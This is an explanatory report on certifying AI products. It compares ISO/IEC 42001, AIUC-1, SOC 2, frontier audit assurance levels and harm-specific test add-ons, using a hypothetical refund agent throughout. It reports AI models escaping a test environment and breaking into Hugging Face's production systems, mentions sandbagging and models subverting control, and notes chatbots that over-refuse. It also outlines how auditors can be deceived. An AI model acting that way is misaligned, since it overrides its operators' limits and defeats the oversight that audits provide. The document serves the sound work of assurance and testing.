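# Third-party certification of AI products: assurance levels, harm-specific add-ons, auditor accreditation and platform listing rules

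## What an AI certificate says and who stands behind it

To certify an AI product, an independent organisation checks it against published requirements and, if it meets them, issues a certificate that buyers, insurers and regulators can rely on. Certification bodies examined boilers, lifts and medical devices long before companies sold chatbots, and companies have bought certificates for their quality management for decades. By late 2026, a company that sells an AI system can choose among several schemes written for AI. These schemes differ considerably in what the certifier examines, so two certificates with similar logos can support very different conclusions.

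The field as a whole is called conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, follows the international vocabulary in defining it as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The requirements can be detailed (the system must never pay out more than a set amount) or general (the company must manage its risks), and the assessment can end in a fail. A reader of any certificate therefore has to find out what the assessor examined and against which requirements.

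As a hypothetical example, a software company develops a customer-service agent and sells it to an online shop. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. This one answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $200 without asking a human. It refers larger refunds to the shop's staff. The agent runs on a language model that the software company rents from a model developer. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells a real customer-service agent, lists among the common risks data leakage, hallucinations (confident false statements), prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that the agent reads) and unsafe tool calls, which for this shop could mean refunds to the wrong person.

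### From accreditation body to buyer

The shop cannot inspect the software company, so it relies on others who can, but each vouches for something narrower than the shop might think.

The accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, is the party furthest from the product. It checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the private firms doing the checks. CEN-CENELEC describe accreditation as the last level of public control in the system. The accreditation body vouches only for the certification body's work in a stated activity and does not examine the refund agent itself.

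The certification body vouches that the thing it assessed met the requirements, on the evidence its auditors gathered. (How much evidence, and how hard they looked, is a matter of the assurance level.) Different international standards govern different kinds of checking work:

- ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifying management systems
- ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products, processes and services
- ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories
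- ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection
- ISO/IEC 17029 for verification and validation

Accreditation bodies themselves work under ISO/IEC 17011. A firm can show that it is able to audit a company's management without showing that it can test an agent.

The developer vouches that it gave the auditors complete records and that the version it ships is the one they assessed, since no outsider can monitor these things all the time. The shop comes last in the chain, and it is the one making promises to its customers. It also uploads its own returns policy, connects its payment account and may raise the refund limit. Each of these choices can put the agent in a configuration the certifier did not assess.

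This chain does not include the scheme owner, which writes the requirements. ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for agents. According to the American audit firm Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate itself, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar split, in which BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits governance, policies and operational controls. Buyers may see a well-known auditor's name next to an AIUC-1 certificate, but the auditor did not make the decision to certify.

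The meaning of "accredited" varies in AI certification. Schellman called itself the "first accredited auditor" for AIUC-1 in a headline, but used "authorized" in the text. AIUC, which owns the scheme, gave that approval. Schellman's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 came from ANAB, which owns neither standard.

### Who does the checking

Practitioners sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the software company tests its own agent. In a second-party check, the shop or a consultant working for it tests the agent before the shop buys it. In a third-party check, the tester is an organisation that neither supplies the agent nor intends to use it. Only third-party checks can lead to certification.

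Ranking these by independence alone would be wrong. The software company knows its agent best and can test it every day, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. The shop can test the configuration it cares about, with its own policy and order system, but it rarely gets to inspect the agent's internals. An independent body saves a hundred shops from each doing the same work, but it usually examines a standard configuration, and the developer usually pays for the assessment.

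EU law relies on first-party checks more than many buyers probably assume. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues show that for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, the provider follows an internal-control procedure without a notified body (a certification body that a member state has designated for such work). The refund agent would very likely not count as high-risk, in which case the Act would not require a conformity assessment.

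### Evaluations, audit reports and attestations

Sellers tend to present any document from an outside firm as if it were a certificate. The differences are worth keeping.

An evaluation is a measurement. For example, a tester sends an AI agent 1,000 refund requests, finds that it paid 12 it should have refused, and publishes the number without having to decide whether it is acceptable. An audit report is longer and describes what the auditor examined and found, including shortcomings. Developers often share it only under a confidentiality agreement. A certificate is a short document that records the certification body's decision that the requirements are met. The scheme's rules set how long that decision stands and when the body must withdraw it. In a product scheme, the certification body normally draws on both an evaluation and an audit report, with testers measuring, auditors reporting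 and a separate reviewer deciding.

"Attestation" has two meanings. In the international vocabulary, it covers any formal statement that something meets requirements, including certification and accreditation. American accountants use it for an engagement in which a certified public accountant (CPA) reports on something for which another party is responsible. SOC 2 is the best-known example in the software industry. The criteria belong to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and licensed independent CPAs use them to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems, as Umesh (2026) notes in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*.

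A SOC 2 engagement ends in a report with the accountant's opinion, not a certificate, although vendors often write "SOC 2 certified" on their websites. The opinion can carry reservations, and the report lists the controls that failed when the accountant tested them. A badge shows neither, so a shop that wants these details needs the report itself. Issuing a report instead of a certificate does not make SOC 2 less independent than certification. A comment letter on file with the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, notes that the AICPA's standards require CPAs to be independent "in both fact and appearance" and govern how they perform the work and report the results.

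Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, from an audit firm, argues that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were never meant to validate an AI system's accuracy or deal with bias. Sensiba sells an alternative, the agreed-upon-procedures report, in which a CPA carries out tests settled in advance with the client and reports the findings, leaving the reader to judge them. The firm therefore has a reason to stress the gap, but it seems right about it. From a SOC 2 report on the software company, the shop could learn who is able to log in to the servers and whether anyone reviews that access, but not how often the agent pays the wrong person. Some accountants do see SOC reports as a foundation for work on AI. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of EY points to what they cover, such as how a company governs development and whether its developers are competent, though these are still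 facts about the company rather than its product.

### Certifying a company's processes and certifying a product's behaviour

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and routines with which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation must set an AI policy, assess its systems' risks and their impact on people, choose controls to address them, justify the controls it leaves out, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An accredited certification body then audits the organisation in two stages, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Stage 1 covers the management system's documents and design, and stage 2 checks whether the system works in operation. The certificate is valid for three years.

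No step in this sequence requires an auditor to send the refund agent even one message. The standard sets no maximum error rate and lists no attacks that a product must withstand. The company decides how much risk to accept. If the software company studied the risk of wrong refunds, recorded it properly and decided that one wrong refund in fifty was tolerable, it could still keep its certificate, provided it had followed its own procedure and had its controls running.

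There is still a good case for certifying processes. An agent may change every week, and a certifier cannot retest every version, but its developers' habits change more slowly. A company with a working management system is also more likely to notice a fault and has someone responsible for fixing it. However, a buyer would be wrong to treat the certificate as a finding about the agent.

A product certificate covers a named product in a stated version and configuration, and the certifier needs evidence of how that product behaves. CEN-CENELEC prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, as the basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. International guidance on building conformity assessment schemes for AI systems is still a draft, open for comment until 3 November 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), so the owners of today's schemes wrote them without a settled international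 template.

Buyers can confuse the two for several reasons besides careless reading. The same firms often offer both kinds of certification: Schellman offers SOC reports, ISO/IEC 42001 certification and AIUC-1 audits. BSI's AIUC-1 page lists its accreditation by three bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 as a reason to choose BSI, although that is a different standard that certifies something else. Process standards also tend to be described in terms of outcomes. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that ISO/IEC 42001 offers a way to ensure that organisations use AI in a transparent and safe manner, which a hurried purchasing manager could easily read as a statement about the product. It can also be unclear whose certificate it is. Any organisation that provides, develops or just uses AI can apply, so the model developer, the software company and the shop could each hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for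 the same refund agent, each covering different people and routines.

The schemes also overlap. Sensiba notes that a company with ISO/IEC 42001 has a head start on AIUC-1, because both call for similar controls in governance and data security. AIUC-1 combines tests of the agent with an audit of the company's controls. The EU AI Act regulates products, but it also requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) presents a new standard, EN 18286, for that system. Few schemes cover only the product or only the company's management, so it is more useful for the shop to ask the seller which requirements someone checked by running the agent.

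### Schemes on offer in late 2026

| Scheme | Object | Owner | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | ISO and IEC | Certification bodies such as BSI and Schellman |
| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC | AIUC |
| BSI schemes of October 2026 | High-risk biometric systems; language-model performance; product risk management | BSI | BSI |
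| Joint AICPA and AIUC offering (pilot) | A company's controls together with its AI systems or agents | AICPA and AIUC | A CPA firm for the SOC 2 part, AIUC for the AIUC-1 part |
| EU AI Act conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system | European Union | The provider itself for many uses, a notified body for others |

AIUC-1 already has prominent holders, including KPMG, which announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability. BSI's three schemes are only weeks old. Singal (2026) reported the launch on 16 October in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One of the three concerns risk management, so together they cover both process and behaviour.

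The joint offering became public three days later, when Bramwell (2026) described it in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* as a review of the business risk that AI systems and agents pose. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The table lists who issues each of those components separately. The combined product may divide the work differently when it launches in full, which Journal of Accountancy expects in early 2027. The table omits Germany's TÜV inspection organisations because their joint AI programme also starts in 2027. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the programme's pilot included a software company and the police of Baden-Württemberg.

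### Two certificates for the refund agent

Suppose the software company obtains both kinds. Its process certificate might read roughly like this:

> The certification body confirms that the company operates an AI management system for developing and providing customer-service software, and that the system meets ISO/IEC 42001. This certificate is valid for three years.

The shop can conclude from this that the software company has assigned responsibility for the agent, assessed its risks, and shown auditors records of its controls in operation. The phrase after the comma is the scope, which is worth checking carefully because a certificate covering only the company's analytics software would not apply to the refund agent.

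The product certificate would be more specific:

> The certification body confirms that version 3.1 of the refund agent, with the refund tool switched on and a $200 limit, met the scheme's requirements in tests that ended on 1 October 2026.

Here the shop learns that testers tried to make this version misbehave and that the results were good enough for the scheme. Scope matters again because, according to Schellman, an AIUC-1 assessment begins by defining which agents it will cover, and companies with several typically start with the riskiest. A seller with one certified agent and four uncertified ones can truthfully say it has a certified agent, even if the shop is buying one of the other four.

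Neither certificate would include the number of wrong refunds to expect in a month, which is probably the figure the shop wants most. That number depends on the shop's customers, how many of them are fraudsters, and what new tricks the fraudsters devise after the tests are over. The certificates also wouldn't cover the returns policy that the shop uploads. If that policy breaks consumer law, an agent that applies it without error will break the law in every conversation. If the agent pays out $40,000 to the wrong people over a weekend, the certificates don't determine who bears the loss. That depends on the shop's contract with the software company, or on an insurance policy if either of them has bought one.

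## How assurance levels are defined

The refund agent's product certificate showed only that the agent had passed. A scheme can add a level, such as "Level 2" or "Gold", so that buyers can compare certified products. The level can measure how deeply the auditors checked the product, how strict the requirements were, or how dangerous the use is. Buyers tend to read any level as a mark of quality, but only a level based on strictness comes close to measuring quality.

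A scheme that awards points for both the depth of the audit and the strictness of the standard met could give the same level to products with very different results. Suppose two refund agents are both certified at Level 3. Auditors spent three months on the first, read its logs, and established that it wrongly pays about one fraudulent request in 50. Other auditors spent three days on the second, relied mostly on the seller's own figures, and concluded that it wrongly pays one in 1,000. A shop couldn't tell from the level that the first agent's result is worse but better established. If the scheme also raises the level for dangerous uses, an agent that moves money could outrank one that only answers questions about opening hours, and a shop might pay extra for the higher-level agent in the belief that it is safer.

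A scheme's rules should set stricter requirements and deeper audits for more dangerous uses, but the label should report the danger, the strictness of the requirements and the depth of the audit separately. For the refund agent, the label could state that the agent can pay out $200 per request, that the scheme tolerates one wrong payment in 1,000, and that auditors had access to the logs for two months.

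### Four levels for frontier companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for grading the depth of AI audits. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for the most capable ("frontier") AI. Its 48 authors include staff of AIUC and of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, which could be hired to do such audits.

Assurance levels come from accounting, where an engagement gives either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, accountants mainly ask questions and compare figures, then report that they noticed nothing to suggest the client's statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and state positively that the statement is fair. In both cases, the level describes confidence in the conclusion, which need not be favourable. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor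 could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
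| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

**AAL-1** covers one AI system. Auditors query several versions of it from outside, see its written reasoning and the scores it gives to possible next words, and can switch off the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. They also get an organisation chart, a few documents and the company's written statements. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities such as writing working exploit code, make limited attacks on the system, and interview key staff. This can reveal capabilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It can't reveal capabilities that take skill to draw out, systems the company didn't mention, or anything the company deliberately hides.

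**AAL-2** extends the audit to company practices. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and its safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe). They interview staff in safety, security, policy and product. They also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests), and build a statistical signature of the model to check that customers are using the audited model. Auditors can then catch negligence, cherry-picked results, and rules that staff ignore. They can still miss problems in the parts they didn't sample, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud.

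**AAL-3** covers everything the company does. Several audit organisations work there for years, with full access to the models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision. Someone other than the company pays them. They should detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs, but could still be fooled by compromised monitoring tools, collusion among several parties, or hardware that was tampered with before it arrived.

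**AAL-4** assumes that the company is well funded and actively trying to cheat. It is modeled on arms control, and one use the paper proposes is verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of the hardware, and rely on cryptographic records of what the chips ran. These checks should detect even relatively small hidden training runs, but they might miss entirely new evasion techniques or unknown weaknesses in the cryptography.

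The levels differ most clearly in what the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they trust most of what the company says. At AAL-2, they assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A reader who can't accept a level's assumptions shouldn't rely on the conclusion of an audit at that level, however long the audit took.

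The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to its cost figures, and one investigation suggests they may be too low when auditors have to read what AI agents did. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used roughly $400,000 of API credits (paid access to AI models) on analysis alone when it investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. That amount matches an AAL-1 budget and excludes salaries. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long.

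### Whether AAL-2 arrived on time

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The date they gave for AAL-2 has passed. No published audit appears to carry an AAL label, so the only way to tell whether an audit meets a level is to compare it with that level's description.

By mid-2026 none did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases of evaluators working inside a developer. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, whose internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.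 The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Both engagements went beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but AAL-2 calls for months of work and a much wider view. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave access to their most capable internal models, but its assessment window was only four weeks.

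Access improved in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions didn't make the audit shallower, since the evaluators saw the evidence, but outsiders must rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

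OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. That is long enough for AAL-2. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which is close to one of AAL-2's methods. But the restrictions are considerable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported narrow scopes, a list of pre-approved employees for Apollo to talk to, and no access to internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

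By late 2026, the components of AAL-2 existed at two companies, but in separate engagements and without a lead auditor responsible for the whole assessment. Judging by the public evidence, the estimate for AAL-2 was at least half a year too early. The early-2027 date for AAL-3 depended on large investments starting soon, and it looks optimistic because assessors still need permission to interview staff.

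### Auditing the company or the product

The AALs grade audits of companies, and Brundage and colleagues chose that unit deliberately. An audit can be right about the thing it examined and still mislead about the company, which they call an abstraction error. They describe four forms:

- *Portfolio blindness*: auditors examine the flagship product while a riskier internal tool or custom version goes unexamined.
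- *Configuration drift*: the company changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit.
- *Unsafe assembly*: each component passes on its own, but the combination fails, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat carries it out in small steps as an agent.
- *Boundary mismatch*: the public service is well defended, but the stored model isn't, and a thief can run a stolen copy without any of the safeguards.

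The argument is convincing for a frontier developer. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running inside OpenAI, so a certificate for a product on sale would not have covered them.

The shop instead wants to know whether one agent will pay the wrong people. A favourable audit of the whole software company could hide one bad agent among nine good ones, and at AAL prices it would also be too expensive for most small vendors. Portfolio blindness misleads only a reader who assumes a product certificate covers the whole company, and a clear scope statement largely prevents that. The other errors do affect product certificates, so the auditors should test the agent fully assembled, with the refund tool connected, and should include the system where the company stores customers' order histories.

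Using the levels for products means changing what auditors examine as well as shrinking the budget. The software company rents its model, so it can't show auditors the training logs or the model's internals. Only the model developer can, so a product auditor would have to rely on an audit of the developer or state that nobody checked them. The software company can show auditors the agent's standing instructions, its tool permissions, real refund decisions and past incidents. Auditors would also look for wrong payments and leaked addresses instead of help with cyberattacks.

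In a product version of the first level, auditors might attack a copy of the agent from outside and accept written statements about everything else. At the second level, they would read the instructions and the code around the model, repeat some of the company's own tests, examine a sample of real refunds, and confirm that shops receive the version tested. The third level would also give them a continuous feed of refund decisions and the right to examine anything. Probably no refund agent would justify the fourth level.

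### Levels for effort and levels for failure rates

Engineers settled on two quite different kinds of level long before AI schemes appeared.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. At EAL1, evaluators test the product's functions against its specification. By EAL4, they also review its design and part of its source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a mathematically formal design and proofs about it. The seller states in a separate document which threats the product is meant to resist. A product can therefore rise from EAL2 to EAL4 on additional evidence alone, without becoming more secure. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed a well-managed and non-hostile community of users. The evaluation was fairly thorough, but it did not show that Windows 2000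 could withstand determined hackers.

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL is a claim about how reliably a product will perform a safety function, such as stopping a press when a hand enters it. Engineers analyse the hazard to determine how reliable the function must be. For functions in continuous or frequent use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years.

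Current AI agents fail far more often than these limits allow. A refund agent that handles 100 fraudulent requests an hour and wrongly pays one in 1,000 of them fails once every ten hours on average, which is 10,000 times as often as SIL 1 allows. No one would require a SIL for refunds, because a wrong refund injures nobody, but a shop that wanted an assurance level tied to results would need a similar numerical limit on failures.

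The AALs belong with the Common Criteria, since they grade access, time and methods, and set no failure rate. One reason is that auditors can promise effort in a contract but not a result. A failure rate also needs an agreed definition of failure and a fairly steady pattern of use, but fraudsters change their methods once the old ones stop working. Some frontier harms, such as help with a biological weapon, are too rare to have a measurable frequency. Showing a very low rate would take an enormous number of tests, as the section on testing discusses. Even IEC 61508 doesn't require measured failure rates for software. Unlike wear in a relay, a software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, so the standard instead recommends development techniques for each SIL.

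There is probably also a commercial reason. A company can reach a higher effort level by giving auditors access to more files and paying for more weeks of auditing, but it may have to build a better product to reach a stricter failure-rate level.

### A maturity matrix and its first trials

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried another design, a maturity matrix, in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. The matrix divides an AI system's life into stages, from deciding what problem the system should solve to monitoring it in use, and splits these into about 40 subcategories. Assessors grade each subcategory as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome. They use interviews to assess the process, and data, code and test results to assess the outcome.

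The weakest grade then determines the system's overall rating, from 1 to 4. A rating of 1 means that the assessors lacked the access to evaluate something. A single Lagging grade caps the rating at 2, a single Basic grade caps it at 3, and only a system graded Intermediate or better throughout gets a 4.

The weakest-link rule stops a company from offsetting a dangerous gap with good paperwork elsewhere. But it counts all subcategories equally, so a refund agent with poor records of its design decisions would get the same 2 as one with no plan for stopping it if it starts paying fraudsters. The scale also mixes two of the things a level can measure, compliance (ratings 2 to 4) and access (rating 1), so a system rated 1 may be better than one rated 2. Reporting "not assessed" separately would fix this.

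The researchers tried the matrix on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four employees for the first case and seven people for the second. The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would have missed. The firm had built its tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and it never properly consulted the intended users. In the housing project, a user could not get concrete information on how the tool affected the people it was meant to help.

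Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the framework. Most thought it was sound and easy to learn, though some expected assessors to reach inconsistent judgements. One found it less suited to general-purpose AI, and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these results are limited. The company had already withdrawn the tagging tool, and the researchers collected no data on model performance or other outcomes in either pilot, so they tested only the process half of the matrix. Under a strict reading of the matrix's own rules, both systems would arguably have received a 1.

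### Choosing a level

Brundage and colleagues note that the right level depends partly on the cost of the audit and the cost of an error, but they give no formula. A simple one is to add the audit fee to the loss still expected after the audit, and choose the level with the lowest total:

> total cost = audit fee + (chance of a serious fault × chance that the audit misses it × loss if it does)

This assumes that the company fixes whatever the auditors find, and it leaves out the cost of failing a good product.

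In this example, which uses invented figures, 100 shops use the refund agent, and a trick that works on one works on all of them. Each shop would lose $40,000 over a weekend, for a total of $4 million. The chance that the agent has such a fault is 10%. A light audit costs $30,000 and misses the fault half the time, while a deeper one costs $150,000 and misses it a quarter of the time.

| Choice | Audit fee | Expected loss, 100 shops | Total, 100 shops | Total, 200 shops |
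|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Light audit | $30,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 | $430,000 |
| Deeper audit | $150,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |

With 100 shops, the light audit is the better choice. The deeper audit becomes cheaper overall once more than 120 shops use the agent, even though the agent hasn't changed. A single shop's expected loss is only $4,000, too little to justify either audit. This is much of the reason for sharing a certificate. If an audit cost $300,000, the bottom of the AAL-1 price range, and missed half the faults, the total for 100 shops would be $500,000, more than the total with no audit.

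No one appears to have measured the chance that an audit at any AI assurance level will miss a serious fault, so this is the weakest part of the calculation. A scheme owner can still work out how much the result depends on it. In this example, the deeper audit is the better choice even with 100 shops if the light audit misses more than 55% of serious faults. Concealment could easily push the miss rate that high. If the software company knows about the fault and steers the auditors away from it, a light audit that relies on the company's word may miss it every time. The total for the light audit is then $430,000, and the certificate makes the shops less careful.

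## How harm categories and harm-specific add-ons are defined

Even in a deep audit, auditors mostly find the kinds of fault they look for. The refund agent can pay the wrong person, leak an address or insult a customer, and a scheme written for shops would list those harms. A companion chatbot can seriously harm a lonely teenager without handling money or customer records. A single list of tests for both products would be very long, and much of it would be irrelevant to each.

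A scheme owner can combine a common base with harm-specific add-ons. The base contains what nearly every product needs: access controls, logs, an incident plan, and a notice that the user is talking to an AI. Each add-on contains extra requirements and tests for one kind of harm. This saves money, since nobody has to test a bot that only gives opening hours for insecure code, and it lets the scheme owner bring in specialists only for the harms that require them. However, someone has to decide which add-ons a product needs, and a seller deciding alone has a reason to skip any that its product would fail.

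An add-on needs five parts:

1. **A definition of the harm** that is precise enough for two graders to reach the same verdict on the same conversation.
2. **A description of who causes the harm, who suffers it, and how.** A fraudster who tricks the refund agent behaves differently from an honest customer whom the agent misunderstands, so testers have to imitate both.
3. **A test set** that follows from this description, including ordinary requests that the product should handle normally.
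4. **A pass rule**, which fixes who or what scores the answers and how many failures are too many.
5. **Auditors competent in that harm.** Someone who can break into a payment system may not recognise a suicidal teenager's hints.

In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response gives the example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The company being assessed shows its tool settings, transaction limits and records of what the agent did. Independent testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The assessment report records the acceptance criteria, but AIUC suggests no pass threshold and leaves the financial institution to decide whether the remaining risk is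 acceptable.

### AIUC-1's six domains

AIUC-1 is a single catalogue of requirements, and an agent's capabilities determine which of them apply. It doesn't use the term "add-on". The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Main subjects | Third-party tests it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets and passwords | None of its own |
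| Security | 10 | Prompt injection, access rights, unauthorised actions | Resistance to attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful and out-of-scope answers | Harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks |
| Reliability | 4 | Hallucinations and unsafe tool calls | Hallucinations, tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Failure plans, supplier checks, logs, disclosure | None |
| Society | 2 | Help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | None |

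The data and privacy domain has no testing requirement of its own, but *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists data leakage among the risks that the AIUC-1 technical evaluation covers.

The catalogue grows as products change. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* reproduces the January 2026 version, which had 49 requirements. By July, AIUC had added two requirements that matter most for coding agents, one on leaked credentials and one on security flaws in the code that agents write.

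More specific controls sit below the requirements. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 of them, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. AIUC makes some fairly important controls optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and mechanisms that let people intervene while the agent is running. Human approval of sensitive tool use is a supplemental control. A shop therefore can't infer from the certificate that a person checks unusual refunds.

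According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the applicant and its auditor complete a scoping questionnaire to decide which requirements apply. They consider the agent's capabilities, its architecture and the organisation's ambition. An internal agent with little access to data must meet fewer controls than a customer-facing one that handles sensitive records. Limebear mentions separate sets of requirements for voice generation, automation, code generation and text generation. The refund agent would presumably face the requirements for text and automation, but not for code or voice.

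The safety domain contains three kinds of third-party test, which the applicant must repeat at least quarterly:

- **Harmful outputs** include angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception.
- **Out-of-scope outputs** are answers on subjects the agent should leave alone. AIUC's examples are political discussion and healthcare advice.
- **Customer-defined risks** are further high-risk outputs that the applicant lists in its own risk taxonomy.

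The customer-defined tests come closest to an add-on, because the software company could list "tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't" and have testers check for it. But the applicant also grades each risk's severity by its own risk tolerance. Two companies with similar agents could hold the same certificate after being tested for quite different harms, and a buyer would have to read both taxonomies to see the difference.

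AIUC-1's requirements and controls don't set a numerical pass mark for any of these tests. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories, but not how many they failed or how many failures AIUC would have allowed. In contrast, a technical document issued by a Chinese standards committee in 2024 required at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. It also required a service to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is the national standard that followed. Much of the Chinese list of harms concerns political content, which few schemes elsewhere would copy, but the limit on unnecessary refusals is worth copying because without one, a chatbot that refuses everything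 would pass.

### Where documents are enough

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* states that documentation alone can't satisfy the security, safety and reliability domains, which require adversarial testing. Documentation is sometimes enough in the other three domains. Many accountability requirements, for example, are for documents such as a failure plan, a record of where the company processes data, or a list of the laws that apply.

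A software company can also meet some requirements with documents instead of safeguards. For copyright and trademarks, it can document the protections that its model developer offers, such as a promise to cover the legal costs if someone sues, though such a promise does little to prevent infringement. In the society domain, the company can submit the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AIUC-1 lists detecting and blocking requests for help with these only as a supplementary measure.

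This is sensible for a refund agent, because the model developer has the experts and the access, and terrorists are unlikely to seek advice from such an agent. However, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment of the underlying model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". The same argument applies to AIUC's own society domain. If the software company has trained the model further or switched off a filter, the developer's results may no longer hold for the agent. A certificate should therefore mark these two requirements as based on the model developer's own statements.

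### Three lists of harms

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covers twelve hazards:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- suicide and self-harm
- indiscriminate weapons
- hate, defamation and privacy
- intellectual property
- sexual content
- specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

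Testers send the chatbot prompts about each hazard, and AI judges determine which answers violate MLCommons' written standard. The result is a grade from Poor to Excellent.

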